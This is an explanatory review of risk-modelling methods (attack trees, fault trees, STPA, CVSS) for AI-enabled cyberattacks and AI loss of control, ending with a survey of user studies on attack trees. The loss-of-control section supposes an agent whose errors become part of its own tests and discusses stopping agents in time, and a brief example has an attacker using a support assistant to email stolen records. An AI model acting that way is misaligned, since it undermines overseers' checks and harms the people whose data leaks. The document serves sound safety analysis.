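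In seven of the nine cases, the expected harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It rose most for phishing by amateurs, and fell for ransomware attacks on large companies and for espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead these attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages, so the decrease may come partly from the method. When Murray and colleagues assumed an AI that could solve all the test tasks, the estimated harm was significantly higher than with the AI of October 2025.

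The simulated experts are a weak point. In the one case that both they and human experts assessed, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times as large as theirs. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

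Expected harm is also an incomplete measure of catastrophic risk. A thousand attacks a year that each cost $1 million have the same expected harm as a 1% annual chance of an attack that costs $100 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts may not account well for rare, very large losses, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount.

### What a single AND node hides

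A chain of tactics that must all succeed is an attack tree with one AND node. To avoid assuming that the steps are independent, Murray and colleagues ask for the chance that each step succeeds once the earlier ones have, but this is difficult to estimate. Suppose half of all targets are weak, so that each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, and half are strong, so that each succeeds 30% of the time. Averaged over all targets, each step has a 60% chance. But an attacker who has succeeded at the first step is probably facing a weak target, so the chance for the next step is higher:

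| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all targets | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Average after earlier successes | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.30 |

An expert who gives 0.60 for every step underestimates the risk by almost three-quarters. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar chain to compare AI companies' safety thresholds, and states that it neglects correlation between the stages.

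Testing a whole attack avoids this problem. Anterola and colleagues use results from a simulated company network in which an AI agent must complete 32 steps, though they caution that these results don't directly measure success in real crime. Such tests may have no defenders, which is one reason for caution. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), AI models have carried out multistep attacks on their own in test networks without active defences, but can't yet complete a whole attack against a well-defended target.

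The chain also doesn't show alternative routes. An attacker may get in through phishing or a software flaw, so Anterola and colleagues use an OR node for initial access. Murray and colleagues also split some tactics into techniques and distinguish between an attacker who can try them all (OR) and one who must pick a single technique (CHOICE).

Repeated steps also make probabilities harder to estimate. An attacker may have to move between machines three times, with a 60% chance of success on the first move. If the same method then works 95% of the time on each later move, the chance of making all three moves is 54%. If each move has an independent 60% chance, it is 22%. Murray and colleagues ask for one probability that covers every use of a tactic, so the expert has to do this calculation in their head.

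Finally, the chain treats every step as necessary and as either a success or a failure. But some steps only improve the attacker's chances, and a clumsy break-in may succeed while making the attacker easier to catch later.

Analysts use the same kind of chain for biological attacks. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) describes seven steps an attacker must complete, and judges that access to one biological AI model could make four of them easier. That count doesn't show how much the overall risk rises, because most attempts might fail at one of the other three steps. Anterola and colleagues applied their own method to biological risk and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a numerical threshold.

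### How much detail to include

Murray and colleagues' objections are strongest against a tree that describes one particular network, but an attack tree can be more general. An analyst can put "get into the network" above "phishing" and "exploit a software flaw" without saying which software the target uses. Murray and colleagues split some tactics into techniques in the same way, so their alternative to a detailed attack tree is itself a less detailed one.

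Murray and colleagues concede that using at most 14 steps makes the experts' task harder and may make their estimates worse. More detail would make each estimate easier, but too much would require more estimates than anyone will provide. With five levels of AI capability, each expert would have to make 200 estimates for a tree with 40 leaves, instead of 50 for a tree with 10, not counting any estimates of how the leaves affect one another.

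Their rules for splitting a tactic into techniques are a sensible compromise. They split it when AI would help with some techniques more than others, and include only techniques that are essential to the attack. They don't split it if nobody knows how the attacker would proceed, as is often the case when the attacker is a state, or if the tactic nearly always succeeds.

To save time, they also don't ask how AI affects steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. This matters little for one step, since raising its success rate from 85% to 100% makes the whole attack only 1.18 times as likely to succeed. But raising five such steps from 85% to 100% would make the attack 2.25 times as likely to succeed.

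Nuclear power analysts can use much more detail because they have records of past failures and can test components. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), they model thousands of scenarios by combining fault trees with event trees, which work forwards from an initial problem. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues argue that this approach needs significant changes for general-purpose AI because its failures are hard to specify in advance.

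Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, list the right level of detail as an open question. The question has legal consequences because the code of practice for the EU's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what counts as state of the art. Some researchers use Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds, as in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

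### Accidents in which nothing fails

Loss of control is harder to estimate than misuse. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out that there is no established way to divide it into measurable steps, and that no rate can be calculated because no catastrophic case has occurred. They also set aside fault trees, because these trace accidents to failed parts, while some accidents happen when parts work as intended but interact badly.

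They use **System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)** instead, along with two related methods. STPA treats safety as a matter of control, meaning who gives commands, what the commands act on and what information comes back. Suppose a company has an AI agent that updates the software for its payment service, and a team that can stop the agent. The analysis has four stages:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The loss is that customers can't pay. The hazard, a state of the system that could lead to this loss, is that faulty software is running.
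2. **Control structure.** Engineers give the agent tasks, the agent changes the software, and the team reads the agent's logs and can order it to stop.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** The analyst asks how each command could cause harm. The team might not give the stop command, might give it when it isn't needed, might give it too late, or might lift it too soon.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst looks for reasons. The stop command might come too late because the logs take 30 minutes to reach the team.

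If the agent can break the payment service in five minutes, the team will always be too late, even if the logs are accurate, the team reacts immediately and the stop command works. A fault tree might have an OR node over failures of the logs, the team and the command. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the tree gives about a 3% chance that the company can't stop a harmful change in time, when the true chance is 100%.

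An analyst could correct the tree by adding a leaf for "the stop command comes too late", so the objection is mainly about how analysts look for leaves. Someone who asks which parts could fail may never consider the delay, while STPA requires analysts to ask about the timing of every command. The objection is also weaker against attack trees, because their leaves are actions. For example, an attacker can use a support assistant to email stolen records without the email program failing.

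Gradual changes are harder to put in a tree. Carlucci and colleagues describe a coding agent whose work slowly becomes part of the tests and examples that people use to judge its later work. If the agent keeps making the same kind of mistake, the tests may come to accept the mistake as normal. No single event causes this shift, and the process feeds back on itself.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that the most advanced AI systems need this kind of analysis because they combine many processes, such as input filters, identity checks and incident response, which may interact in ways that studying each one alone wouldn't reveal. He cites a trial at Google, which concerned the reliability of its services, not AI. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that, if fixed, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.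 Mylius also finds that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, but that doesn't show it finds more than a carefully made fault tree.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) provide a table of AI-related causes for analysts to use as prompts. (This is a different Barrett from the author of the fault tree.) They cover a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains AI, and leave out systems with several AI agents and systems that improve themselves. They don't claim that STPA is better than other methods or finds every hazard. If nobody could control a very advanced AI, no control structure would work, but they suggest that an analysis might at least warn designers not to build it.

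STPA also depends on agreement about what counts as a loss. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that engineers have traditionally used it where people agree on what is unsafe, such as an aircraft that could crash. There is less agreement about AI. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its future isn't in itself a catastrophe. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues report the view that losing control is a harm whatever happens next. An analyst has to choose between these views before drawing a fault tree or starting an STPA.

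More detail doesn't remove these limits. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that an analysis is valid only within the boundaries it sets, and that more detail makes it easier to assume a system is safe because its analysis is complete.

### The case for keeping trees

A tree can mark what the analyst has left out. Barrett and Baum include nodes such as "other seed AI" and "other failure", which show that the list may be incomplete. Murray and colleagues instead drop scenarios they consider unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. This makes the work manageable, but AI might make such an attack possible. As they recognise, their method also has trouble with attacks that nobody carries out today, because zero attackers multiplied by any increase is still zero. In a tree, the analyst could mark the branch for such an attack "impossible without AI" and check it again whenever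 a more capable model comes out.

A tree can also show which estimates matter most. Murray and colleagues do something similar for their four factors by working out how much each contributes to the increase in harm. Because the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. For the example in which harm rose from $50 million to $180 million, the shares are:

| Factor | Change with AI | Share of the increase |
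|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | × 2 | 54% |
| Attempts per attacker | No change | 0% |
| Chance of success | × 1.5 | 32% |
| Damage per success | × 1.2 | 14% |

In their results, no factor is the most important in every scenario. Among the tactics, AI helps most with initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage, though this also varies.

These shares show where AI has increased the harm, but not which defence would reduce it most. Even if phishing accounts for much of the increase, blocking it may achieve little if attackers can exploit a software flaw instead. An OR node in a tree shows this alternative.

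STPA alone can't rank the hazards it finds. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank them because the public lacks the operational data needed to estimate likelihood and severity. A company with that data could use STPA to find a tree's leaves, then use the tree to compare them. In the payment example, the fault tree originally put the chance of being unable to stop a harmful change at 3%, and making the logs perfectly reliable would lower it to 2%. Once the analyst adds the 30-minute delay before the logs arrive, the chance is 100% even if the logs are perfectly reliable. It would fall to 3% if the company got the logs to the team fast enough to stop the agent within five minutes.

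## How complete and repeatable the trees are

An attack tree can use AND and OR nodes correctly and still omit the attack that an intruder will use. Even a tree that includes that attack can lead its owner to pay for the wrong defence, as in the example of the shared administrator's account. Most experiments with people test whether they can read and draw well-formed trees. There is less evidence about whether the trees are complete, and very little about whether they lead to better decisions.

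### How many threats people find

Opdahl and Sindre (2009) compared attack trees with misuse cases in two experiments with students. A misuse case diagram starts from what legitimate users do with a system, such as ordering a drug, and adds what an attacker might do and how to prevent it. According to *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025), the students found more threats with attack trees but had similar opinions of the two techniques.

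Karpati and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2014 with practitioners at their own workplaces. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* reports that the practitioners also tended to find more threats with attack trees. Misuse cases tended to draw their attention to threats from earlier stages of development, so a team designing a new system may have reason to use both.

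The agreement between students and practitioners suggests that the advantage may carry over to expert teams. But an attack tree can be incomplete even if it helps people find more threats than another method does. For example, if a system has 40 serious threats, and people find 12 with attack trees and 9 with misuse cases, those using attack trees find a third more but still miss 28.

Schiele and Gadyatskaya describe an evaluation of STRIDE in which computer science students found threats that were largely correct but missed many others. An evaluation of LINDDUN, a method for privacy threats that includes a catalogue of threat trees, had the same result. Neither study tested ETSI's threat tree, but it is also a short list of categories, so analysts who use it may miss many threats too.

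Experts miss threats as well. Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues used bow-tie diagrams to compare students with experts. The students found most of the threats and consequences that the experts had identified, and some that the experts had not. The main difference was in the defences, where the students concentrated on preventing incidents and experienced professionals seemed to give more weight to responding to them. Counting threats alone would not reveal this difference.

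The result of a single experiment can also be misleading. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes a study comparing a visual and a textual method of risk assessment. In the original study, people identified threats more effectively with the visual method. When the researchers repeated it, the two methods were statistically equivalent in the quality of the threats and security controls that people identified. The advantage of attack trees over misuse cases, however, also appeared in a repeat study.

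### Reading and drawing trees

Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees*, ran two experiments on whether people understand attack-defence trees after a short training session. The first had 25 participants, all students, researchers or professors, and only four of them worked on security. The second had 49, nearly all of them computer engineering students. About four-fifths of each group had no previous education in attack-defence trees. These are the average shares of correct answers:

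| Task | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 24 true-or-false statements about the notation | 78% | 81% |
| Answer 9 yes-or-no questions about familiar attacks | 91% | 92% |
| Make 9 changes to existing trees | 61% | 75% |

Broccia and colleagues set 60% as the threshold for sufficient understanding. All results except those for the changes in the first experiment were significantly above it. They conclude that people find the trees easy to understand but harder to use in practice.

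The threshold is low for the first two tasks, because guessing every answer gets about half of them right. If the participants in the first experiment guessed whenever they didn't know, a score of 78% means they knew about 57% of the answers. That is slightly below their score for changing trees, where guessing helps much less. The questions about familiar attacks still have the best result after this correction, at about 81%.

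The improvement in the second experiment may have come from using pen and paper, since some participants in the first had trouble with an online diagram editor. The second group also knew more about similar notations, so the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

Experts should be able to read the trees at least as well as students, but Broccia and colleagues warn that practitioners may approach them differently. The test used small fragments about burgling a house, opening a safe and attacking a bank account, so it doesn't show how well anyone would follow a large tree of a real system. Participants also weren't asked to calculate a cost or a probability.

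Schiele and Gadyatskaya looked at whether readers need a technical background. They gave a 90-minute lecture to two groups of students at Leiden University and then tested the 102 who agreed to take part. Of these, 53 studied computer science. The other 49 mostly studied law, governance or policy, and had an average of two and a half months' programming experience. These are their average scores on each concept:

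| Concept | Limited technical background | Computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 91% | 89% |
| Leaves | 40% | 70% |
| Countermeasures | 51% | 61% |
| Attack vectors | 34% | 45% |
| Levels of abstraction | 26% | 37% |

Only the difference for leaves was statistically significant. Schiele and Gadyatskaya conclude that both groups can use the trees effectively. The table supports the weaker conclusion that the law and policy students were usually not much worse than the computer scientists. Both groups got most questions on attack vectors and levels of abstraction wrong. The result for leaves is also a practical problem, since analysts assign costs and probabilities to the leaves.

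The students did better at drawing trees. In one exercise, they turned a written description of an attack into a tree. The researchers had written the description from an existing tree, so there was a correct answer. Of the 89 trees, 57 (64%) had the same numbers of attack nodes, defence nodes, leaves, AND nodes, OR nodes and levels as the original. The chance that two randomly chosen students both matched these counts is therefore about 41%.

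Real analysts would probably agree less often, because the description already contained the structure of a tree, whereas analysts who start from a hospital's network also have to decide what the attacks are and how to split them. But a tree with a different shape isn't necessarily wrong, since it can still represent the same attacks. Schiele and Gadyatskaya know of no established way to measure how similar two trees are, so it is hard to say how repeatable attack trees are.

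The students also drew trees for attacks they chose themselves. One of the researchers rated 58 of the 87 trees (67%) as largely complete, but only 43 (49%) as splitting their goals in a largely meaningful way. These ratings are weak evidence of completeness because the researcher had no independent list of attacks to check the trees against.

Some students broke the rules of the notation. They mixed AND and OR children under the same node or attached several countermeasures directly to one attack. Adding an intermediate node would fix either mistake. Other students gave a node two parents. Schiele and Gadyatskaya count this as an error because their notation requires a proper tree, but it is also the usual way to show a step that serves two branches. Whether a diagram is well formed therefore depends on the analyst's definition.

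### Wording and notation

In an earlier experiment by Lallie and colleagues, people with a computer science background did better than others with both fault trees and attack graphs, and attack graphs were more effective than fault trees. Schiele and Gadyatskaya suggest that their own result differed because of the labels. Some of the earlier fault trees had labels such as "sshd_bof(1,2)", which stands for an attack from one computer on a flaw in another's remote login service. Schiele and Gadyatskaya avoided trees with such terms. If they are right, a manager may be able to follow a tree with the label "break into the server through its remote login" but not one with the code.

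Changing a diagram's appearance seems to help less. *Improving Attack Graph Visual Syntax Configurations* (Sherzhanov, Atlam and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack graph with brighter colours, denser lines and more varied shapes on 37 experts and 46 non-experts. The changes did not significantly improve the non-experts' understanding of the attacks.

Readers also have to learn a new notation from one diagram to the next. Lallie, Debattista and Bal (2019) examined more than 180 diagrams in *A Review of Attack Graph and Attack Tree Visual Syntax* and found over 75 visual styles for attack graphs and over 20 for attack trees. Many attack graphs don't show whether an attacker needs all the conditions for a step or only one. In one example, the attacker needs both an account on one computer and access to the login service on another, but a reader could take the diagram to mean that either is enough.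 A defender who made that mistake might block both when blocking one would stop the attack.

### When analysts score the same attack

Two analysts with identical trees can still reach different results if they give the leaves different values. This can happen even with CVSS, which offers only a few options for each value. In the healthcare method described earlier, an attack with the maximum exploitability of 3.89 had an overall score of 7.5, which CVSS classes as high. Now suppose a second analyst makes one different judgement:

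| Second analyst's judgement | Exploitability | Overall score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first analyst's | 3.89 | 7.5 | High |
| The attacker must be on a nearby network | 2.84 | 6.5 | Medium |
| The attacker needs an ordinary account | 2.84 | 6.5 | Medium |
| A user has to do something, such as click a link | 2.84 | 6.5 | Medium |
| The attack is complex | 2.22 | 5.9 | Medium |

Any one of these disagreements changes the class. Even if two analysts had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of the four values, and those chances were independent, they would agree on all four only 66% of the time.

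ETSI's scores have the same problem near a threshold, where a single point can change the risk class. If 70% of analysts give an attack a total of 13 or less and 30% give it 14 or more, two analysts chosen at random will put it in different bands 42% of the time. Far from a threshold, the same amount of disagreement may not change the band. If analysts' totals for the email attack on the support assistant ranged from 1 to 7, they would all rate it Basic.

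An organisation can measure how repeatable its scores are by having two analysts score the same ten attacks separately. If the analysts disagree, they can compare their reasons and write more precise instructions. Schiele and Gadyatskaya did something similar when they rated the quality of students' attack trees. Two researchers wrote criteria, applied them separately to a sample and discussed the results. Their ratings matched on the second attempt.

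Such practice could also help users of MATRA, whose ratings rely on expert judgement. It improves agreement but may not improve accuracy, because two analysts can learn to make the same mistake.

### Trees that software draws

Software can produce the same tree every time from the same input, which partly solves the repeatability problem. Whether the tree is complete depends on the input.

Eze and colleagues tested their method for cutting down an attack graph when the intruder's target is unknown. They compared it with simpler methods, such as keeping only the places within a fixed number of moves. Their method did better than the simpler ones that ignored travel times, and it never removed the intruder's target from the graph.

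That result shows only that the trees are complete relative to the graph and its time estimates. Suppose the intruder was last seen ten minutes ago, and the graph gives twelve minutes for a route through the basement. The software will leave that route out. If the intruder runs and takes nine minutes, the tree is missing a real attack, even though the software worked correctly. Eze and colleagues also found that the choice of target was sensitive to changes in the strategic values they had assigned to locations. If the software picks the wrong target, it will draw a tree for the wrong goal.

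Hussain and colleagues instead check the attacks in a tree that a person has drawn. For their satellite, which uses a camera to dock with another craft, the process has four steps:

1. **Find a pattern.** The software compares the words in a leaf with the attack patterns in the CAPEC catalogue and gives the analyst a shortlist. Words in a pattern's name count three times as much as others. The analyst confirms the match.
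2. **Use a rule.** The analyst writes the pattern as a general rule. For false camera data, the rule is that if an attacker can alter some information, a channel carries it and nothing authenticates the channel, the attacker can violate the information's integrity.
3. **Apply it to the system.** The analyst specifies that the information is the satellite's estimate of its position and the channel is the camera connection. The software then checks the conditions against a list of facts about the satellite.
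4. **Search for a successful attack.** A model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach, looks for a sequence of events that ends in the violation. If it finds one, it returns the sequence as an example.

If the operator adds authentication to the camera connection, one of the rule's conditions is no longer true. The software reports which condition failed, so the analyst can see which countermeasure blocked the attack.

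The model checker also tests whether the conditions for an attack can ever occur. Without this test, an attack might appear to fail only because those conditions never arise in the model. For ordered nodes, the checker searches for ways to complete a later step before an earlier one.

The method has trouble with some patterns. Eavesdropping and intercepting network traffic are different attacks in CAPEC, but they share a rule because the method's vocabulary doesn't distinguish a network from other channels. A "forced deadlock", in which an attacker makes parts of a system wait for one another indefinitely, doesn't fit this kind of rule because it depends on how the system behaves over time, not on a fixed list of facts.

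Hussain and colleagues use the satellite as a worked example of their method and have not yet published accuracy figures. They have paired a set of leaves with the CAPEC patterns they consider the best match, and plan to compare the software's suggestions with these pairs. They also plan to measure how many patterns they can write as rules and whether the results agree with those from a model built by hand.

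Even a perfect version of the software would check only the attacks already in the tree. If the analyst forgot that someone could bribe an operator, the software wouldn't add that attack. Hussain and colleagues mention related work by Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy that comes closer to testing completeness. That method attaches conditions to each node and uses a model of the system to define when the nodes beneath a goal cover it completely. It would still miss any attack that the model leaves out.

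Language models can suggest attacks that nobody has put in a formal model, but researchers need a good way to check the results. In the penetration-test exercises described earlier, 70–90% of the nodes in a language model's graphs matched those in experts' graphs. This measure can miss serious errors. In the hospital example, an attacker needs both a staff login for €400 and a way onto the network for €1,000. If a model produced the right three entries but made the goal an OR node, every entry would match the expert's tree, but the calculated cost would fall from €1,400 to €400.

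A comparison could also count the AND and OR nodes, as Schiele and Gadyatskaya did. That would catch this error but miss a tree with the right number of each in the wrong places. A better method would be to compare the attacks that each tree represents and check their costs. The expert's tree may be incomplete, so someone should examine the model's extra attacks before counting them as errors.

### Whether trees improve decisions

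People's opinions of a method are a poor guide to its benefits. Opdahl and Sindre's students had similar opinions of attack trees and misuse cases, although they found more threats with attack trees. In Broccia and colleagues' first experiment, people who understood the trees better also found them easier to use, but this relationship largely disappeared in the second. Schiele and Gadyatskaya mention a study of Protection Poker, a game-like method for estimating security risks. Students found it acceptable but thought it had little effect on their project's security.

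None of these experiments measured whether a system became more secure. A direct test would give several teams the same system and the same budget for defences, with only half of the teams using attack trees. Penetration testers who didn't know which teams had used the trees would then attack each system. If the systems defended using attack trees were harder to break into, that would be much stronger evidence that the trees improve security than a longer list of threats would be.

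A single organisation can use a simpler method, checking after each penetration test or real attack whether its tree already contained the route the attacker took. If testers found 20 working routes over several years and 14 were already in the tree, the tree covered 70% of them. Its coverage of all working routes could be lower, because testers may overlook the same attacks as the analysts. The organisation could also record whether it had chosen a defence against each of the 14 and whether that defence had worked.
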